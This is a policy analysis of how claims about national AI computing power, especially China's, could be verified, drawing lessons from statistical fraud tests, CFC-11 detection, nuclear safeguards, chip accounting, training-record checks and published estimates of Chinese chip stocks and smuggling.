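The best argument for these tests is that they help auditors choose what to audit. Muller suggests using them to guide supervisors, and Ghanem and Zhang suggest that monitoring agencies could use theirs to find manipulators. In May 2026 the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) reported that the internal discipline team at its survey office in Gansu province had built and tested software to screen survey data. The software combines Benford's law with checks for sudden changes over time and for survey sites whose data are suspiciously alike. The discipline team passes anything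 suspicious to the survey staff, who check it before anyone is held responsible. A trial run was due next.

The same issue of the bureau's newspaper describes another program, which a survey office in Yongcheng already uses. Staff enter a target for average income and acceptable ranges for growth, and the program adjusts how much each household counts until the results fit. Statisticians often adjust such weights to match known facts, such as an area's population, but here staff can set a target for one of the things the survey is supposed to measure. The average could therefore be wrong even if every household's answers were genuine and passed a digit test.

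### Testing reports of computing power

These tests can't check a single national total. China's figure of 2,185 EFLOPS begins with 2, as do 17.6 percent of the numbers in a set that fits Benford's law. If invented numbers began with each digit equally often, 11.1 percent of them would begin with 2. Someone who had put the chance that the figure was honest at 50 percent would then raise it only to 61 percent. Even this small change is meaningless, because the first digit depends on the unit. The same chips would typically come to 4,370 EFLOPS, which begins with 4, if they were counted at 8 bits instead of 16.

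Adding earlier totals doesn't help much. Cano-Rodríguez calculated that a test needs at least 11 numbers even if 99 percent of them are false. The ministry's totals also form a single rising series, so the first digit of each depends largely on the total before it.

Returns from individual sites would be more useful. Chinese operators already enter each of their larger centres in an official register, and these centres vary greatly in size. If honest returns fitted Benford's law, Cano-Rodríguez's results imply that a set would need to contain about this many false ones before the test could be expected to notice:

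| Returns in the set | False returns needed | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 39% |
| 500 | 92 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 132 | 13% |

China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in late 2024, so about a third of their returns would have to be false. Honest returns might not fit the law anyway, because companies often buy chips in round numbers and the register excludes small centres.

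Tests of last digits have a similar problem. In *What the Numbers Say*, Beber and Scacco (2012) proposed testing election results by checking whether the last digits of vote counts are spread evenly from 0 to 9, as they should be in honest counts. But many AI servers hold eight chips, so an honest chip count will often be a multiple of eight, which can't end in an odd digit. Electricity readings in kilowatt-hours would suit this test better.

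Utilisation is a more promising figure to test because Beijing wants every data centre to reach 60 percent. Suppose 400 centres report figures spread fairly evenly between 40 and 80 percent. About 20 should fall in the two points below 60 and 20 in the two points above. If 8 fell below and 32 above, the probability of a split at least that uneven in that direction arising by chance would be about 1 in 11,000. But operators can control utilisation much more precisely than cities can control the air. A centre at 59 percent could cut its prices or run pointless jobs until it reached 60. A shortage of centres just below 60 would therefore show that operators were responding to the target, and auditors would have to find out whether the chips had really been working and on what.

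Investigators could also look for too many whole percentages, as Kobak and colleagues did. The register should record the hours that chips worked and the hours they were available, and investigators should calculate the percentages themselves. Otherwise, honest operators who round 71.4 percent to 71 would look like fabricators.

**Comparing the figures within one return** needs no large sample. Suppose a chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.5 when idle. A site with 10,000 chips and 70 percent utilisation should then draw

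10,000 × (0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 11,300 kilowatts

If it reports 6,000 chips, at least one of its figures is probably wrong. It might have only 5,300 chips, or its utilisation might be 11 percent. An operator who knows the formula can make the figures agree, but only by reporting a false power figure, which an auditor could check against electricity bills.

None of these tests would detect a change made to the national total after honest returns were added up, which is what Cavallo suspected Argentine officials of doing with inflation. A Benford's law test would also miss a government multiplying every site's capacity by 1.5, since multiplying all the numbers by the same factor preserves the pattern of digits.

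| Criterion | Statistical tests of site-level compute returns |
|---|---|
| Independence from the reporter | Low: all the numbers come from the operators or the government |
| Cost of faking | Low for anyone who knows which tests to expect |
| Size of error | Large: with 500 returns, a first-digit test could miss 90 false ones |
| Direction detected | Mainly crude invention and figures adjusted to meet a target; no undeclared sites |
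| Cooperation needed | The government has to release the individual returns |

An inspector who used such tests to choose sites to visit would need one with few false alarms. Suppose 20 of 400 sites filed false returns. A test that catches half of those sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones would flag about 14 sites, 10 of which filed false returns. With the error rates from Deckert and colleagues' simulation, it would flag about 137 sites, only 8 of which filed false returns.

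## Physical traces and material balances

Physical evidence is harder to fake than a consistent set of figures. Some activities unavoidably leave a residue, such as a gas that escapes into the air. Some materials are scarce enough for inspectors to draw up a material balance, which compares what a country started with and received against what it has used and has left, to see whether any is missing. Atmospheric scientists used a residue to discover that somebody was making a banned gas long after reported production had fallen almost to zero. Nuclear inspectors use both residues and material balances.

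### A banned gas in the air

Factories once used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam and refrigerators. In the upper atmosphere it releases chlorine that destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to stop producing it by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam was still leaking CFC-11, but the leaks should have shrunk every year, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

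Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, measured CFC-11 in air samples from remote stations. Its concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 part per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

A short sum turns concentrations into emissions. The atmosphere destroys about one part in 57.5 of its CFC-11 each year, so

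emissions = change in concentration + concentration ÷ 57.5

Each part per trillion weighs about 24,000 tonnes across the whole atmosphere. With rounded concentrations of 250 and 230 parts per trillion, the sum gives:

- 2002–2012: −2.1 + 250 ÷ 57.5 = 2.25 parts per trillion, or 54,000 tonnes a year
- 2015–2017: −1.0 + 230 ÷ 57.5 = 3.0 parts per trillion, or 72,000 tonnes a year

Montzka and colleagues' fuller model treats the northern, southern and upper atmosphere separately. It gave 54,000 tonnes a year for the first period and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

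Sunlight destroys CFC-11 high in the stratosphere, so if winds carry less of the gas up there, its concentration falls more slowly even if emissions haven't risen. Simulations with real weather data suggested that changes in circulation could explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 percent. Most emissions come from the north, and in the simulations the difference grew only when emissions did.

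Old foam was also a poor explanation. If reported production was accurate, the share of stored CFC-11 that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolishing old buildings would release some, but those releases should have come first in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

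### Running the wind backwards

The first clue to the source came from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where air from eastern Asia arrives every autumn. After 2012, samples with more CFC-11 also tended to contain more of two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. But Hawaii is too far from Asia for the samples to show which country was responsible.

Matt Rigby and colleagues looked more closely in 2019, using measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. For each measurement, they ran a computer model of the winds backwards to find which areas the air had crossed on its way to the station. Such a model shows how much a given emission in each area would add to the reading, so with enough readings, scientists can solve for the emissions.

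In a simplified case with two regions and invented numbers, every 1,000 tonnes a year from region A adds 1 part per trillion to Monday's reading and 0.25 to Tuesday's. The same emissions from region B add 0.5 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. If the station measures 10 parts per trillion above the background on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, then

A + 0.5 × B = 10

0.25 × A + B = 6

and the only solution is 8,000 tonnes a year from A and 4,000 from B. The real calculation has many more regions and readings, and errors in both the winds and the measurements, so it gives a range of answers.

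CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* places most of this increase in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The increase from eastern China made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has traced the rest, because there are too few monitoring stations. Even the stations at Gosan and Hateruma mainly receive air from a part of eastern China where about 35 percent of the country's people live.

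UN Environment (2018) reported that the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had pointed to eight Chinese factories as a main source of CFC-11. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* reports that the group's undercover investigators found 18 companies in ten provinces using the gas.

From 2010 to mid-2018, China's own inspectors uncovered only 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tonnes, according to China Daily. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that unreported production worldwide averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. The range is wide because most of the gas stays in the new foam, and air measurements detect only what has escaped.

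China's environment ministry rejected the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Cooling Post reports that eleven working groups took part in a nationwide crackdown in summer 2019, and that a court punished the head of a foam company in Huzhou for using CFC-11. Global emissions of the gas fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, give or take 6,000, which returned them to about their level before 2013. The link between CFC-11 and the other gases at Mauna Loa also disappeared. Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in emissions, which came too early for the pandemic to explain it.

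CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls this the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol. The air samples proved that some production had not been reported. They could not show whether officials in Beijing knew about the factories, so they are not evidence that the government lied.

Discovery also took about five years from the first rise in emissions, and it depended on stations that need funding. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the network that monitors the ozone layer was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The same kind of check also showed that emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, were five times what countries reported for 2023. Scientists traced 40 percent of those emissions to eastern China, according to EHN's *China's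 chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*.

### North Korea's 100 grams of plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, its first list of nuclear material. The list included a small amount of plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium and which can fuel a bomb. North Korea said it had separated about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon site, which is too little for even a crude bomb, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994). According to the IAEA's 1993 report, North Korea said it had separated plutonium in only one campaign, in 1990.

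Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the process, and the plutonium's age could test this story. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which resets the clock. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the time since separation is

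t = 14.3 × ln(1 + R) ÷ ln 2

A ratio of 0.05 means someone separated the plutonium about one year ago, 0.10 about two years ago, and 0.16 about three. If there had been a single campaign, every sample should have given the same date. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A second test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. Chemical separation doesn't change this share, so plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the agency's results did not match the plutonium and waste that North Korea had declared. Some of the waste therefore came from separating plutonium that inspectors had not seen.

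The IAEA could conclude that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and had more than it declared. It could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms, according to an account published by the United Nations. A trace of plutonium shows when someone processed a batch but not how big it was. The reactor could have produced either amount. At its full heat output of 25 megawatts, a reactor of this type makes roughly 20 grams of plutonium a day, or 100 grams in about five days and 6 or 7 kilograms in a year.

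More waste would have helped settle the question, because its volume and composition show how much fuel went through the plant. The IAEA suspected that two sites at Yongbyon held such waste. Officials had already visited one, a building, and workers had covered the other with earth and landscaped it. In a statement about talks in late 1992, the IAEA's director general recalled asking to take samples at both. The North Koreans replied that sampling would not be "normal" on that kind of visit. They later refused a formal special inspection too, and in March 1993 they announced that they would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from having nuclear weapons. Thirty years after the first declaration, the IAEA (2022) still could not verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete.

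### Measurement error in a large plant

Inspectors who do have access keep accounts of nuclear material much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and ends with 540, then 10 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. But the plutonium is in solutions, powders and scrap, and nobody can measure all of it exactly. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the amount that goes through the plant, or 80 kilograms, a gap of 10 kilograms is almost no evidence that any plutonium is actually missing.

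Inspectors who accept false alarms in 5 percent of honest years can raise the alarm only when more than about 130 kilograms seem to be missing. A thief who took 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 to 6 percent. The chance would reach 95 percent only if the thief took more than 260 kilograms, enough for about 33 bombs. Closing the accounts every month would help, because less material would pass through between measurements. If the errors shrank in proportion, a theft of about 22 kilograms in one month would have a 95 percent chance of detection. That is still enough for almost three bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

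A balance is more powerful when it also counts isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different weights. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* gives an example for uranium. In 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, there are 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. A plant might turn this amount into 4 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, containing 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium, containing the other 3.5. If the owner declared only 2 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, the depleted uranium should contain 5.3 kilograms of uranium-235, or 0.53 percent. An inspector who measured 0.35 percent would know that some uranium-235 was missing.

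South Africa passed a check of this kind after it gave up its six bombs. The IAEA used old operating records to recalculate the daily output of the country's enrichment plant. The result was within 25 kilograms, or about 5 percent, of the declared stock. Official accounts had understated how much uranium-235 was in the waste, and the difference could have looked like missing bomb material. Measurements of sample cylinders confirmed the IAEA's higher figure. Unlike North Korea, South Africa also let inspectors visit any relevant site and interview former staff.

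For a country with a long nuclear history, even a very accurate method can leave a large amount of plutonium uncertain. Neutrons in a reactor slowly change the isotopes of impurities in its graphite blocks, and inspectors can use those changes to estimate how much plutonium the reactor could have made in its lifetime. The National Academies put the error at as little as 2 percent. The American reactors at Hanford made 76.4 tons of plutonium, and 2 percent of that is about 1.5 tons, enough for nearly 200 bombs.

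### Iraq's undeclared sites

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. The accounts for that material balanced, but Iraq was also running a secret weapons programme with equipment and material it had never declared. A material balance cannot detect undeclared material, because it only shows whether material entered in the accounts is missing.

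In Iraq, the IAEA inspected only declared sites and had no power to search the rest of the country. It could ask for a special inspection if it thought a state's information was inadequate, but it had no evidence to justify one there. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although every programme it missed was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

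The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol, an agreement open to states since 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories for enrichment equipment and buildings next to nuclear sites. This makes concealment harder because more declarations have to agree with one another. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to collect tiny traces of nuclear material. Baker also stresses that they can investigate a suspicious site, perhaps after a government shares intelligence from spies or satellites, without the political tension of a special inspection.

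Baker knows of no major failure where the Additional Protocol applies. This record is encouraging, but few states are known to have attempted a serious violation, and the record would not include any that were successfully concealed. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it.

### Why computation leaves no lasting residue

AI chips give off heat while they work, but it is gone within hours, so detecting a secret training run by its heat requires watching the right building at the right time. CFC-11, by contrast, stays in the air for decades, so scientists could detect new production years after it began and thousands of kilometres away. Chips also wear out with use, but the wear doesn't show what they computed.

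Inspectors also cannot tell from heat whether the computing was legal. Any new production of CFC-11 beyond a few exempt uses broke the treaty, whereas most AI computing will be legal under any plausible agreement. A data centre that trains a banned model gives off the same kind of heat as one that answers everyday questions.

The most durable product of a training run is the model itself, a file of numbers that fits on a few disks. Its owner can delete it or hide it. Outsiders can study the model and estimate the minimum computation needed to train it, but only if the owner releases it.

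### A material balance for chips

Chips are better suited to material accounting than to detection through physical traces. Baker explains that the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because getting them is the hardest step in building a bomb, and because they are rare and give off radiation. Advanced AI chips are also hard to get, because very few factories make them and only a handful of companies make the fast memory they need. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so counting 10,000 chips has none of the measurement error of measuring plutonium dissolved in a tank of acid.

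The errors come from incomplete records. Suppose a country had 400,000 AI chips at the start of the year, imported 250,000, made 150,000, retired 40,000 and exported 10,000. It should have 750,000 at the end. If outsiders know the imports to within 50,000, domestic output to within 40,000 and retirements to within 15,000, the errors combine to

√(50,000² + 40,000² + 15,000²) = about 66,000

If the government declared 900,000, errors alone would explain a gap that large in either direction only about 2 percent of the time. The country might be inflating its figure, or it might have smuggled in 150,000 chips and then declared them honestly. If it declared 600,000, it might be hiding chips, or sellers might have reported deliveries that never arrived. (The next section fills in such a balance for China from sales and trade records.)

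A chip owner could divert working chips by reporting them as broken. If 3 percent of a company's 100,000 chips fail each year and it reports 5 percent, it can move 2,000 working chips to a secret site every year. Over five years that adds up to 10,000 chips, about as many as it takes to train a large base model. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring owners to hand over each broken chip, which is simpler than any method of accounting for plutonium stuck in pipes.

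Other differences from plutonium are harder to fix. Chips give off no radiation, and legitimate businesses buy and resell them all the time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will always be about enough for a bomb, but the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as chips and training methods improve. An accounting error that was harmless one year could therefore conceal a whole project a few years later. The first balance also needs a reliable count of the opening stock, but millions of AI chips have been sold around the world and no one has kept a common register.

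### Training records as evidence

A developer's records can show whether its account of how it trained a model is possible. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in the model and each token that it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose a national champion claims to have trained the model at 16-bit precision on 2,000 H100s in 30 days. Even at peak speed, those chips could do only 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, which is less than the training required, so the claim is false. At 8-bit precision, the same chips would need to reach about 58 percent of their peak, which is high but possible. An inspector who had the finished model could check its number of parameters, but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

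Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter test in 2023, and Baker cites that work as a sign that checking training may be technically feasible without exposing private data. It has three parts:

1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model's numbers at that moment.
2. The developer keeps the training data, the program and a series of saved copies of the unfinished model.
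3. An inspector collects the fingerprints from a sample of chips and checks that they match the saved copies. The inspector then re-runs some stretches of the training to see whether each copy really leads to the next.

Checking a training run by re-running parts of it resembles comparing plutonium with waste in North Korea, because in both cases two products of the same process have to match. If a developer had faked a tenth of a run's 1,000 stretches, a random sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false stretch. Re-running those 30 would take 3 percent of the computation of the original run.

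But a developer writes its own training records, whereas nobody can alter the rate at which plutonium-241 decays. The National Academies point out that laboratories can test old paper for recent changes, but that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate. A developer might invent a training history that leads to the finished model. To prevent this, the inspector needs to receive the fingerprints during training, from chips the developer can't tamper with. Re-running the training also rarely gives exactly the same results, because chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders and round the sums. The inspector therefore has to allow small differences, and a forger could try to hide changes within them.

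| Criterion | CFC-11 in the air | Chip balance | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the reporter | High: stations in other countries collect the samples | Medium: foreign sellers' records cover imports, but not domestic output | Low, unless the inspector receives secure fingerprints during training |
| Cost of faking | Very high: nobody can take the gas back out of the air | High for sales by foreign companies, lower for breakdowns and smuggling | High if the inspector chooses what to re-run, low if the developer can write the history afterwards |
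| Size of error | About 40 percent of the rise in emissions | About 9 percent of the stock in the example above | Small for a declared run, unlimited for one left out |
| Direction detected | Hidden production | Both, though a gap has several possible causes | False accounts of declared runs, in either direction |
| Cooperation needed | None from the country under suspicion | Sales, customs and retirement records | The model, data, program and saved copies |

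A developer could still leave a whole training run out of its records, as Iraq left out whole sites. Compute accounting, which compares declared work with what the chips could have done, might not expose it. At 40 percent of peak speed, training the model in the example takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, and 10,000 H100s provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. The secret run would use less than 5 percent of that, which the owner could easily pass off as idle time.

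## Counting chips from sales and trade records

To balance a country's chip account, an inspector needs to know how many chips came in. The government may not disclose this, but the companies that sold the chips also keep records. Two parties' reports of the same transaction are called counterpart records, and an outsider can compare them. If Nvidia reports selling 100,000 chips to Chinese customers, China should have about 100,000 more chips. A buyer who wants to understate the purchase needs the seller to understate it too, and the seller may have no reason to.

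### Missing imports and smooth growth

Economists used counterpart records to find tax evasion at China's border. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared what Hong Kong reported exporting to China in 1998 with what China reported importing from Hong Kong. For each of 1,663 kinds of product they calculated

gap = ln(exports reported by Hong Kong) − ln(imports reported by China)

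and tested whether the gap grew with the Chinese tax on the product. Each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3 percent larger. Suppose Hong Kong reports exports of $100 million and China reports imports of $80 million. If the tax were 10 points higher, China would report only about $60 million.

The two sets of records also differed for innocent reasons. Hong Kong's re-exports to China, meaning goods from elsewhere that passed through its port, were worth more than five times its exports of its own goods. Chinese customs officers sometimes recorded re-exports as Hong Kong goods, so for the average product China reported more imports than Hong Kong reported exports. The same tax applied wherever the goods came from, so no one gained from this confusion, and it should not have grown with the tax rate.

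Importers often evaded tax by relabelling goods. In 1996 the highest and lowest taxes on similar kinds of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between export and import records was 64 percent larger for the kinds with the highest tax. The next year China taxed all furniture at the same rate, and that 64 percent difference shrank to about 3 percent. Because the importers were deceiving the Chinese government, this case shows that counterpart records can reveal errors in a national figure even when the government that published it was honest.

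*Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2019) checks China's reported growth against its trading partners' export records. A booming economy buys more from abroad, and other governments have no obvious reason to misreport what they sell to China. The correlation between import growth and GDP growth was about 0.79 in countries with the best statistics, 0.36 in those with the worst, and 0.6 in China.

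Fernald and colleagues took 14 Chinese indicators, including GDP, electricity use and rail freight, and removed the long-term trend from each. They formed all 16,383 possible combinations and reduced each to a single index of its indicators' shared movement. The index that best followed trading partners' exports to China and Hong Kong combined eight indicators, not including GDP. Official GDP growth had been implausibly smooth since 2013, while the index and the exports continued to fluctuate.

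Bank lending did particularly badly, which supports Chen and colleagues' decision to leave it out of their check on China's growth. Fernald and colleagues explain that Beijing expands lending when the economy slows, so loans can grow quickly while the economy does not. However, because the test removes trends, it can detect only false ups and downs and would miss a government that added two percentage points to growth every year.

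### A count of China's chips

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published an attempt by Aqib Zakaria to count all the AI computing power available to China. Zakaria estimated how many chips of each type China had obtained, converted the numbers to H100e and added them up:

| Source | Best estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
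| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| *Chips inside China* | *1.82 million* | |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The estimate of legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and its rival AMD are public companies that report their revenue. The chips changed as the United States tightened its export controls. In October 2022 it restricted chips that were both fast and well connected, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. A year later it banned those too, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20, which it sold until April 2025. The legal and domestic lines break down like this:

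| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba's T-Head chips | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Eight other Chinese makers | 725,000 | 133,000 |

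Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic line. Its output is harder to check than Nvidia's sales because it is not publicly traded and publishes less. Buyers' records help a little. ChinaTalk, summarising reports in the Chinese business press, describes tenders in which the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile sought more than 9,200 Ascend servers. At four to eight chips per server, that is about 37,000 to 74,000 chips.

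Even counts of legal chips can differ widely. The Chinese magazine *Caijing* estimated that China added 700,000 H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips in 2024, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated more than 1 million H20s and 550,000 Huawei chips. According to *Caijing*, most people in the Chinese industry did not believe the higher estimate.

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain item in the count. Chinese companies can legally use advanced chips in other countries through the cloud, including at a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk combined what was known about such projects in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain number thousands of times and records the spread of the results. One uncertain number was a multiplier for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies what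 share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

The overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is what one gets by adding up the four low ends and the four high ends. That is too cautious if the errors are unrelated, because all four estimates are unlikely to be far too high at once. For the chips inside China, combining the errors by squares, as in the chip balance in the previous section, gives

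- low end: 1.82 million − √(65,000² + 258,500² + 344,000²) = about 1.4 million
- high end: 1.82 million + √(110,000² + 893,000² + 196,000²) = about 2.7 million

This is an approximation, since the ranges are lopsided. The uncertainty about smuggling causes nearly all of the error on the high side.

### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central estimate is almost 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's. The paper combines two estimates because every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

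To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, Epoch AI added up the cases alleged in American indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. In the largest, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In another, records showed that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia surveyed Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may or may not have gone to China.

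Epoch AI then reduced the total for allegations that might be false and raised it for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment changes the total far more. If 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips reached China and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 520,000. With a detection rate of 10 percent it would be 1.3 million, and with 80 percent about 160,000. Epoch AI considers any rate from 10 to 80 percent possible, and its central guess of 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

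It estimated the Chinese end of the trade by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. Reselling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise, and reporters had found 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, and others filled orders for thousands. This method gave 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases.

| Smuggled H100e | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
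|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk based its estimate for 2024 on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as H100s, although CNAS thought about a third were weaker A100s. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree mostly about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes that about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s. Prosecutors and the *Financial Times* both found evidence of a large trade in Blackwells.

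The three estimates overlap, but this is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because Epoch AI modelled its dealer estimate on CNAS's and all three rely on many of the same news reports. One new case can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's simulation gave 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it.

### Estimating chips from the work they do

A day after the supply count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, who started from the work that China's AI industry does:

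1. Running finished models for chatbots, businesses, video generation, surveillance and other uses keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training needs another 128,000 or so, which makes about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so China has 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or about 2.8 million H100e.

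Corvino and Zakaria each arrived at 2.8 million and compared numbers only after both had finished. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, though ChinaTalk took it as a sign that they might be on the right track.

The last step determines the result, and its 20 percent figure is an educated guess based on conversations and other people's estimates. Corvino's own range of 10 to 30 percent gives results from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, which is wide enough to include almost any plausible supply count.

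The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. Step 2 adds the chips that are waiting for users, and step 4 then divides by the share of chips that are working, which makes sense only if the number being divided includes only working chips. Averaged over a year, training keeps about 34,000 H100e busy (298 million H100e-hours divided by 8,760 hours). Adding the 237,000 gives 271,000, and dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The original result would be right if 20 percent were the share of chips in service, busy or not, but ChinaTalk doesn't define it that way.

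Finally, the demand estimate covers chips that China has bought, while more than a third of the supply total is capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without that rented capacity, the supply total would be 1.82 million, which lies between the corrected and uncorrected demand estimates. The two methods are therefore compatible, but the demand estimates are too uncertain to confirm the supply count.

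Some of the inputs are also guesses. Corvino assumed that Chinese business use was 40 percent of the American level. Corvino also added 50 percent to the training time that the company DeepSeek had disclosed for one of its models, arguing that Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate it, so the estimate can't be used as evidence of underreporting.

### Checking the official total

China's official total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS at FP16, or about 1.61 million H100e. That is 12 percent below ChinaTalk's count of 1.82 million H100e inside the country. Replacing the smuggling estimate in that count with Epoch AI's raises it to about 2.03 million, which puts the official total 21 percent below it. ChinaTalk did not use the official figure in its count, and the figure came up only in a reader's comment under the article.

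The official total is consistent with the count and shows no sign of being inflated. At the low end of the count, 1.4 million H100e, the official total would be about 16 percent too high. Even if all three estimates of chips inside China were at their lowest, the count would be 1.15 million and the official total would be 40 percent too high. This makes it very unlikely that China doubled its total, but it can't rule out that China exaggerated by a tenth. At the high end of the count, 2.7 million, the official total would leave out about two-fifths of the country's chips.

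Several discoveries could overturn this result:

- **A different unit.** Chipmakers sometimes advertise a "sparse" speed, twice the normal one, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers. If every operator had entered sparse speeds, 1,590 EFLOPS would be only about 800,000 H100e, and the official total would be missing more than half of the chips in the count.
- **Chips that are not running.** The count includes chips in warehouses and makes no deduction for broken ones. If a third of the 1.82 million were in boxes or out of order, only 1.2 million would be in service, and an official total of installed capacity would be about a third too high.
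- **Fewer Huawei chips.** If Huawei had made half as many as ChinaTalk thinks, the count would fall to about 1.47 million, slightly below the official total.

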